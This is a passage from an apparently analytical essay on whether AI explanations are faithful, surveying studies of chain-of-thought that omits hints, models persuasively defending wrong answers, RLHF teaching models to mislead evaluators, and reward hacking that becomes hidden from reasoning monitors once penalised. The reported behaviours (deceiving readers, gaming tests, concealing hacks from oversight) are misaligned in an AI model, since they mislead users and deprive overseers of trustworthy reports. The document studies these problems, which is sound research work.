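Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both versions got wrong. The version trained on human highlights tended to display sentences that supported the wrong answer, while the other displayed more sentences that supported the right one. A reader of the preferred explanations would therefore have had less reason to doubt the mistake. The researchers call the sample too small to be conclusive. If their published accuracies describe the same two classifiers, both were wrong on only nine reviews. Still, they asked whether an explanation should best support a decision or call it into question. The workers' task had favored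 explanations that supported the decision.

### Learning to write what people write

Researchers likewise trained early generators of written reasons to imitate human explanations, such as those in e-SNLI, regardless of the computation that had led to the model's answer. Some later added a filter. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) describes a project in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote several explanations for the same example and a second system kept the most acceptable one. The filter discards explanations because people would find them less acceptable, which makes it a one-step example of premise 4.

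Later language models learned from all kinds of explanations written by people, and Kunz and Kuhlmann expected them to pick up human habits, such as naming only one or two of many causes and using illustrations. Someone who explains that 12 divided by 4 is 3 by describing a pizza cut into 12 slices probably didn't work out the answer by imagining pizza. Three raters examined GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions, and a majority of the raters found an explanation in 137 of them. Of these 137 answers, 79 listed contributing factors and 86 included examples or other illustrations.

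The raters found none of the explanations misleading, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view. However, they were looking for arguments for wrong answers, and most of the instructions asked for facts, lists or other routine help. They could not check whether an explanation for a right answer matched how GPT-4 had produced that answer.

### Whether plausibility should be a goal

Jacovi and Goldberg see plausibility as a goal of whoever supplies an explanation, not of its reader. They also object to pursuing it on ethical grounds, arguing that readers don't want to be persuaded that a decision is right, even when it is. When the decision is wrong, pursuing plausibility turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie.

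One objection is that an explanation nobody can understand doesn't help readers find a model's errors. If a selector signals "negative" by highlighting an even number of commas, the highlight may contain everything that determined the prediction, but no reader will notice the signal. Trojan explanations like this one look implausible, so requiring plausibility would seem to eliminate them.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the problem is whether readers can understand an explanation, not whether it convinces them. Readers who can follow the steps can judge for themselves whether the steps are reasonable. The Iran review supports this reply. "Iran" is as easy to read as "disappointed", and it exposes the bias because it is a terrible reason for calling a review negative. So the objection shows that explanations must be intelligible, but not that they should be agreeable. In practice, though,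 Strout and colleagues asked their workers which highlight better supports the answer, and a question like that measures some of both.

A highlight can also be easy to understand without explaining the system's decision. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a customer gives a book holder a long, mixed review, and a system labels the review "positive" and highlights only the word "nice" as its explanation. The highlight doesn't show how the system weighed the praise against the complaints.

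The proposed solution changes the order of the steps. The predictor first makes its decision from the full text. The selector then picks words as evidence, and the system verifies that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This prevents the selector from influencing the decision, and readers know that the highlighted words are enough for the predictor to reach its answer.

However, a verified highlight can leave out words that affected the answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim otherwise. In the worked example above, "disappointed" alone still gave "negative" a probability of 0.55, so it would pass verification. The reader would see real supporting evidence but not the bias against Iran. To catch the bias, someone would also have to remove "disappointed" and notice that the answer stayed the same.

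### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. This reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the answer, though readers may assume it does because it comes first.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always had the same letter, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the letter was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

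*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, repeated this kind of test with models trained to reason at length. The researchers looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer, and used six kinds of hint:

- a user's remark that they think the answer is C
- an earlier turn in which the model had supposedly already answered C
- a black square beside the right option in each of several examples, and beside C in the new question
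- hidden-looking data about the question that includes the answer
- program code that appears to grade the answer
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question but used them anyway.

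Written reasoning leaves things out, as Zaman and Srivastava rightly say any short text must, but some of it is also false. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that value leads to 4. The steps look sensible, so a reader would find the problem only by recalculating the cosine.

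### Newer models

Anthropic reported that these tests no longer worked well on its later models because the models rarely followed hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a forum post based on experiments run largely by an automated research system, found otherwise. All thirty models it covers, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, still followed some hints, although they followed wrong hints less often than right ones. Some GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often but rarely mentioned them, whereas the earlier GPT-5 mentioned them fairly often.

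In all thirty models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint more often when the hint was wrong than when it was right. The typical gap was about 34 percentage points, and it remained at about 20 after checks for two likely distortions. Wrong hints are the ones that cause wrong answers, so readers get a warning more often when they need one, though still far from every time.

The exact rates are less certain than the direction because they depend on the AI judge that decides whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. A newer judge found far more acknowledgement in the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning than an older judge did, and the older judge's result was close to the one Chen and colleagues had published. Many of the newer models also show only a summary of their reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether the full reasoning mentioned the hint, though the summary is still the explanation an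 ordinary user gets.

The source of a hint matters too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked the models about matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a clue to the user's views. The clue was either in the user's message or in something the model appeared to have retrieved with a tool, such as the user's e-mails. It either summarised those views or left the model to infer them.

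Researchers measured how often the answer followed a clue to the user's views, and how often the reasoning for those answers included a stated decision to tailor the answer. If half the answers follow the clue and the reasoning includes such a statement in 40% of those cases, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the user's views without one. In every model, these statements were less common when the clue came from a tool rather than a message, and when the model had to infer the user's views. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably eliminate this difference.

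A user who has just described their politics can guess why the answer agrees with them. They are less likely to suspect the reason if the model found their politics in old e-mails, and the reasoning tended to be less informative in those cases. Gema and colleagues tested only whether the reasoning recorded the decision, not whether it had caused the answers. They counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the clue, so most of the agreement probably did come from the clue.

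### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

The hints in these tests are easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is C" without any intermediate steps, so it has no need to write about the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests what happens when a hint takes work. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, and wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some clues gave the answer outright, while others hid it in a riddle or a calculation. In one, a record of a software change, the answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

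For some clues, a model had at most a 1% chance of finding the answer without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three solutions, out of 21,272 that used such clues, in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. Chen and colleagues apply a stricter standard, which requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, and by that standard the models were not reliable even on hard clues. A model might write that it multiplied 8 by 2 because of a dream. That is a false account of where the numbers came from, but a reader can see that the calculation has nothing to do with the problem.

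METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the reasoning, without the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't, which is excellent discrimination. It did almost as well with clues that gave the answer outright, even though the reasoning often didn't mention them. This is probably because a model that can't solve a problem also can't write a convincing solution to it.

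That is also the main limit of the result. The models had been unable to solve the problems, while a biased answer to a question about a loan or a medical diagnosis may come with reasons that are perfectly respectable. The researchers had also prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. And o3 was looking for one specific kind of cheating. Even so, false alarms would be a nuisance if cheating were rare. If one solution in a hundred used a clue, only about one in five flagged solutions would be a real case:

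(0.01 × 0.993) / (0.01 × 0.993 + 0.99 × 0.038) ≈ 0.21.

Mayne and colleagues studied more ordinary questions and found that explanations from 18 models helped other models predict the original models' answers to slightly altered questions. Predictions improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. The weakest models gave the least informative explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models were not consistently better, and more reasoning helped little.

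These findings are consistent with the experiments with hints. If a model usually relies on a patient's age and cholesterol, an explanation that mentions them can help people predict most of its answers. The same explanation can omit a rarer influence that causes some of the model's mistakes. How well an explanation helps people predict answers on average is therefore a poor guide to whether it will reveal a particular shortcut.

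### The dispute over chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model without further checks. They require that the steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, that the account include every important cause, and that the reasoning be sound. In one of their examples of reasoning that fails, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without noting the correction. The answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would get a different one.

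This last failure is less worrying than the others because users can see the inconsistency. It could make someone reject a right answer, but it wouldn't make a wrong one more convincing.

Some of Barez and colleagues' other evidence is open to the same doubt as deletion tests on highlights. In one example, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't stop the model from answering that the square root of 144 is 12. They suggest that the model can reach the answer in several ways. If so, the deleted step may still have contributed when it was present, just as one of two insults can contribute to a verdict of "personal attack".

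The evidence about how people use written reasoning is stronger. A later version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. It found that 217 depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation, for example by diagnosing errors from it or using it to argue that a system was safe. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. The overall share did not decline over roughly a year. The earlier version had counted 244 papers, so the estimate depends somewhat on the definition, but both counts are a substantial minority.

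The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for monitoring, and that models may depend on it for difficult tasks. METR agrees that nobody should take the reasoning at face value. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, another forum post, argues that the experiment by Turpin and colleagues rules out only the naive view that the reasoning alone determines the answer.

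Whether a written reason exposes an error seems to depend less on the size of the hidden influence than on how much work the model must do to act on it. A plan with several steps will probably leave traces in the reasoning. But a model can act on a preference for the letter B or a prejudice against a country without any intermediate steps, while writing a respectable argument about something else. Many of the shortcuts in earlier sections, such as hospital tags and backgrounds, are just as simple.

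### Rewarding the mention of real influences

Developers can reward a model for mentioning what changed its answer, rather than train it on what people would say. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with two small language models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wants to take credit. It earns the reward if its explanation mentions the secrecy. If an inserted word doesn't change the answer, the model earns the reward by leaving that word out of its explanation.

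Before training, whether an explanation mentioned an inserted phrase had almost no correlation with whether the phrase changed the answer. Training raised the correlation to as high as 0.66, without anyone having to judge whether the explanations sounded reasonable. The correlation was similar on some sets of questions that the models had not trained on.

The researchers also trained models only to predict which insertions would change their answers. These models learned to do so about equally well, but their explanations still largely failed to mention those insertions. So the models had the information but no incentive to include it in their explanations. This counts against the idea that unfaithful explanations are unavoidable and supports premise 4's emphasis on what training rewards.

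The training carried over only weakly to other kinds of influence. After learning to mention random inserted words, one of the two models became somewhat more likely to mention a user's stated opinion when that opinion had changed its answer. The other model did not, and training on users' opinions didn't make either model more likely to mention random words. Cheah and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. A developer could use this method to make a model disclose the kinds of influence included in its training, but would have little assurance that the model would disclose others.

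## What happens when explanations are made to convince

Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for naming what had changed their answers. Developers can also steer explanations towards whatever people accept. Most of the user studies described earlier can't show the effect of doing this, because their explanations weren't designed to persuade. Other researchers have tried to make explanations persuasive by choosing a convincing one from several, telling a language model to argue for an answer, or training a model on a stand-in for people's approval.

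### Choosing an explanation that experts accept

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, asked people with legal training which features a model that advises on bail should use and which it must never use. They then built a model that relied on two of the forbidden features, race and gender. Some of their explanations of this model left out race and gender and cited features the experts considered relevant, such as missed court dates. Experts who saw these explanations were much more likely to trust the model than those who saw explanations that mentioned race and gender.

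The misleading explanations were short sets of rules that matched the model's output for most defendants. Researchers call this agreement fidelity and often use it to measure faithfulness. But an explanation can have high fidelity and still omit the model's only reason. Suppose a model recommends jail for every member of one ethnic group and for nobody else, and the group makes up 500 of 1,000 defendants. Police patrol the group's neighbourhoods heavily, so 450 of its members have an earlier arrest, compared with 50 of the other defendants. The rule "jail anyone with an earlier arrest" matches the model's output for 900 of the 1,000 defendants, so its fidelity is 90%.

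An auditor could discover the problem by looking at the 100 defendants on whom the rule and the model disagree. Of these, the model jails 50 who have no earlier arrest, all from the same ethnic group, and releases 50 who have an earlier arrest, none from that group. But an auditor couldn't see this from the fidelity score alone, and a 90% match sounds reassuring.

Several explanations can match a model about equally well, so someone can choose the most agreeable one without lowering the fidelity score. Lakkaraju and Bastani did this deliberately, but it could also happen by accident, as with the bank's postcode rule. The experts in the study rejected the model when the explanation mentioned race and gender, so they weren't especially gullible. Like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's recidivism example, they had no reason to object to a model that appeared to use proper evidence.

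### Asking a model to defend a wrong answer

A language model will write a supporting explanation for almost any answer. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and picked the second-best answer to each. They told language models to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct, and not to admit that any other was possible. When the question was what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 Turbo defended the wrong option, "trouble", by pointing out that governments face many conflicts and challenges.

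Online workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was before and after they read the explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but the first column is a reason for caution. The workers rated the same answers before reading anything by the models, so the three averages in that column should have been close. They differ by up to 0.78 points, more than any model's explanations changed them, and Ajwani and colleagues report low agreement among the workers. GPT-4's explanations probably did make wrong answers more convincing, but the other two models' effects are too small to matter much.

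The workers also rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, even though every explanation defended a wrong answer. A second task shows how this can happen. One sentence says that two boys in shorts and sandals throw pebbles from a dirt path into water, and another says only that two boys throw pebbles into water. The second follows from the first. The researchers told GPT-4 to argue that it neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, and GPT-4 wrote that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the path. That is true, but it addresses whether the second sentence is complete rather than whether it follows from the first. Another version of GPT-4, which the researchers used to look for persuasive strategies, found this kind of reframing in more than 90% of the explanations for such sentence pairs. It also found selective evidence in 79 of 100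 GPT-4 explanations for the everyday questions. These counts depend on an AI's judgement, but they fit what Costello and colleagues found about conspiracy theories, where accurate claims could still move people towards a false conclusion.

The study included no explanations of right answers, so it can't show whether reading explanations made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They used 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against every answer. The researchers had chosen GPT-4o after four people compared arguments from four models and most often picked its arguments as the most believable, so this study also selected somewhat for believable arguments.

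People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments.

| What people read | Social: right | Social: wrong | Difference | General: right | General: wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
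| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but, surprisingly, lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that the ratings fell because people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious. If someone carefully explains why a dropped glass might break, a listener may start to wonder whether it will.

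These two changes nearly cancelled out, so supporting arguments barely changed the average rating across all answers. But they cut the difference between the average ratings of right and wrong answers by more than 40%. An evaluation that only checked whether explanations made people more accepting would have found almost no effect, even though people had become much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

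Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking a model to argue for several alternatives, to make its selective presentation of any one less misleading. Palta and colleagues tested a slightly different approach, giving people an argument for and an argument against the same answer. People who read both were still worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read neither. The questions tested common sense and readers already knew most of the answers, so the arguments may have mainly confused them. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, but GPT-4o argued against it on the grounds that many people share their bedrooms. Reading the opposing argument could be more useful on an unfamiliar subject.

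The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, which weakens the comparison. Differences between the two groups might explain some of the changes, but they can't easily explain why arguments for and against wrong answers moved the ratings in opposite directions.

Seventeen language models rated the same answers. Supporting arguments raised their average ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points and of right answers by only 0.3 to 0.4. Part of the difference arises because right answers started closer to the top of the scale. Still, replacing human raters with language models would not avoid the problem.

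### Turning up the persuasion

If persuasive wording leads people to accept wrong answers, stronger wording should lead them to accept more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this with 320 participants, who predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a description of the student or person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

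For the extreme version, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write explanations using propaganda and logical fallacies. One explanation called any doubt that a student would pass "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential and determination". The neutral explanation for the same student listed facts, such as two absences and no previously failed classes.

Before collecting data, the researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Neither happened as expected. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Explanations affected how often people followed the AI, but only neutral ones produced a statistically significant increase over showing the prediction alone. The increase was similar but less certain for persuasive explanations, and it seemed smaller for extreme ones. People may have found the propaganda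 in the extreme ones ridiculous. They also saw the right answer after every decision, so they could learn that grand language didn't make a prediction more reliable.

The most relevant results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the main results and which therefore count as weaker evidence. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every group, but explanations increased their acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. The main results point the same way. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it more often without becoming more accurate, then for two-choice questions

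0.7 × (increase in a) = 0.3 × (increase in b),

where a and b are again the chances of accepting a right and a wrong output. The increase in b must be more than twice the increase in a. If people followed the AI 5 percentage points more often overall, for instance, a would rise by about 3.6 points and b by about 8.3. The study can't rule out a small change in accuracy, so the true ratio could be different.

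Two other results were also exploratory. People took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only when the whole text had appeared. About 23% of those who read persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations outperformed the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation or none, but this difference could be due to chance.

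This experiment shows that a plain, sensible explanation can make people follow an AI more often without improving their decisions. It doesn't support the idea that acceptance rises steadily as wording becomes more persuasive. The prompts relied on a guess about what would persuade people, and the guess seems to have been poor at the extreme. Training doesn't need such a guess, because it can reinforce whatever persuades people.

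### Training on approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The language model then answers many more questions, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely. If people tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the reward model can learn not to penalize it, and training then doesn't discourage the language model from making it.

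Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. They distinguished three rewards:

- The true reward depends on whether the output is right. Developers want this, but measuring it is usually too expensive.
- The human reward depends on whether a person with limited time thinks the output is right.
- The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human reward. The training procedure uses only this one.

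In the first task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other from general comparisons of chatbot answers. Afterwards, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right.

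The second task was programming. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, and each problem had 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests, so during training they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own tests.

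| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The last row compares acceptance on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. After training, evaluators in the first setting were wrong more than half the time, even though they could read the passage. Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of these errors came from hesitation over right answers. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the originals and wrote slightly more tests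 for the trained models' programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the results either.

The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. In one, the model started by defending answer A and finished by defending answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it invented were more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate parts that an evaluator could check. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

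Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. In earlier work, such a detector had detected almost perfectly when a model was writing the flawed code it had been deliberately trained to write. On the model Wen and colleagues trained, it did little better than guessing. They conclude that methods developed on deliberately planted deception may fail when misleading behaviour arises by itself.

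### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the code for the reading task gave the reward models only the question, the two answers and the argument to be scored, without the passage. A reward model with only those inputs can score how good an argument sounds, but it has almost no information about whether the argument is right.

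The language model received little more, because the software cut the passages off so early that only about a tenth of a typical one remained. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to determine the answer. When they repeated the original training, the language model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time. Because it could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't reward it for doing so, training could improve only how the argument sounded.

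According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. Their first author added that the human judges in an earlier study did not have the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper mentions none of this. A table in the paper's appendix does omit the passage from the reward models' inputs. But it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so most readers would take the omission for shorthand.

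The reply has some merit, since people often rate answers they can't fully check. But the evaluators in this experiment had the passage, so the reward models had less information than the people they were supposed to stand in for. That makes it hard to call the setup standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues then ran the training again with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. (An appendix to the critique gives 36% and 70%, so the starting point is uncertain.)

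The researchers also went back to the shortened passages and hid the passage from the reward model again, while keeping their other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the full passage had helped. But the original pattern of training reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing passage therefore can't fully explain that pattern, which may depend on details such as the choice of language model.

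### What the dispute leaves standing

The critique covers one of the three settings in detail and includes no human evaluators. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat the programming training. They consider it clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and mention that this has happened in real products trained on feedback from users. But they object that this experiment shows little about how strong the effect is when companies use paid raters and a sound setup.

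The software problem doesn't invalidate the human measurements. People with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the training than before. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a narrower situation, in which a model can't find the right answer and is rewarded for sounding right. That could happen outside the laboratory whenever a question is too hard for both the model and its raters. The experiment no longer supports the suggestion that ordinary training produces effects this large even when a model could have learned to answer correctly.

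Nobody has measured whether people would accept more of the corrected model's mistakes. Suppose they did, and the acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment with the same kind of reward model. People would then accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions at 49% accuracy (51 × 0.467) and about 20 at 72% accuracy (28 × 0.702). Users would be slightly better off because the model would make far fewer mistakes. But they would catch only about 8 of the 28 remaining mistakes, which would presumably include the hardest to notice. A company that looked only at accuracy, or only at the number of mistakes users accepted, would see an improvement.

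Wen and colleagues found support for this reading when they trained models directly on correctness. The models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### Pressure on written reasoning

In these experiments, the explanation was part of the answer that earned the reward. Developers also read the chain of thought that comes before an answer to check whether a model is cheating. A common form is reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task as intended. For example, it might write a program that passes the tests it expects but doesn't solve the problem.

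Reasoning can become misleading even when nobody rewards or penalises it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models with rewards that depended only on the final output and contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model earned its reward by exceeding it. In another, the instructions asked for a correct program, but the model earned its reward by writing one that passed only some of the tests. In a third, the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, and earned its reward by preferring the one from Google's Gemini.

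The models learned to do what earned the reward, and broke the instructions 87% of the time on average. In the first task, they wrote answers up to three times the word limit, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Another language model tried to spot the cheating from the instructions and the reasoning, but flagged only 18% of the cases. Yan and Hewitt think this happens because the models mainly reason about what is in their instructions, which don't mention the reward. When they added a description of the reward to the instructions during training, the reasoning became much more informative. In the programming task, one model then wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution".

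These rewards were artificial, since few developers would deliberately reward broken programs, but the experiment is a useful baseline. If a model's reasoning can leave out cheating even when nobody is trying to change that reasoning, the omission doesn't prove that someone trained the model to leave it out. Researchers need to compare training with and without pressure on the reasoning to show that the pressure makes this problem worse.

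*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a comparison, which Google came across by accident. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (gaming a task) also covered the model's written reasoning, which Google had not intended. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the hacks or by no longer writing about them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

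Suppose the model starts with 100 hacks and the number grows to 126, in line with those signs. The hacks it mentions would fall from about 89 to 80, and the ones it doesn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46. A developer who judged the model by its reasoning would think it was cheating less.

In a similar run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the reasoning kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, rather than the kind of drift seen in Yan and Hewitt's models. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and even at the end the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks. Nobody was trying to make the reasoning persuasive. The penalty only discouraged writing things a reader would object to, which is the kind of incentive premise 4 describes. Google cites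 this episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

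## When explanations do help people catch errors

Some explanations let readers check the answer itself as well as judge how good the reasons sound. These explanations make a wrong answer hard to defend, no matter how persuasive the model is, so an explanation can be convincing and still expose errors.

### Checking an answer instead of solving the problem

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they help people verify the answer. In its main example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. To check that answer alone, a person has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person only has to follow the line and check that it never crosses a wall.

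Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions probably take exponential time to find but are quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once.

A cited passage can work in the same way. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born in Ulm settles the question. A saliency map, or heatmap, usually can't do this. It may mark the lungs on an X-ray, but the doctor still has to decide whether they show pneumonia.

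| Explanation | What the reader checks | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route through a maze | Whether the line crosses a wall | The answer is right | Another route might still exist |
| Cited passage | Whether it states the answer | The answer is right if the source is | The answer might still be right |
| Heatmap | Whether the marked area looks relevant | The answer may be wrong | The answer may be right |

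The form of the explanation matters less than whether it gives enough information to answer the question. The sentence about Ulm would do so even as a highlight in a longer article, whereas highlighted praise in a mixed review would not.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores had been enough to produce the improvement without any explanation. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld made their judgements when the results were already known. In two of the five successes, people could also interact with the AI, which might have helped for other reasons.

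Small changes to a task can stop an explanation from helping people catch errors. Suppose an AI has to pick the nearest of three exits, and it explains its choice by drawing a route to that exit. The reader can confirm that the route is legal but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to every exit would help, although the reader would still have to trust that each route is the shortest. For other questions, no explanation can let people check the answer, because it depends on things nobody can observe yet, such as whether a defendant will offend again.

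Checking an answer doesn't require a faithful explanation. If the AI guessed the exit and found a route afterwards, the route still proves that the exit is correct. But Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and an engineer who has to approve a model still needs the planted-fault tests described earlier.

Spotting an error is also only half of recovering from it. In another of their examples, an AI sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always show whether it is right. Avery gets 80% of such pictures right alone and Blake gets 50%. Both accept the AI's right answers and solve the rest themselves, so their expected accuracy is

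Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The explanations expose every error to both of them, yet Blake still gets nearly half the pictures wrong.

### What checking costs

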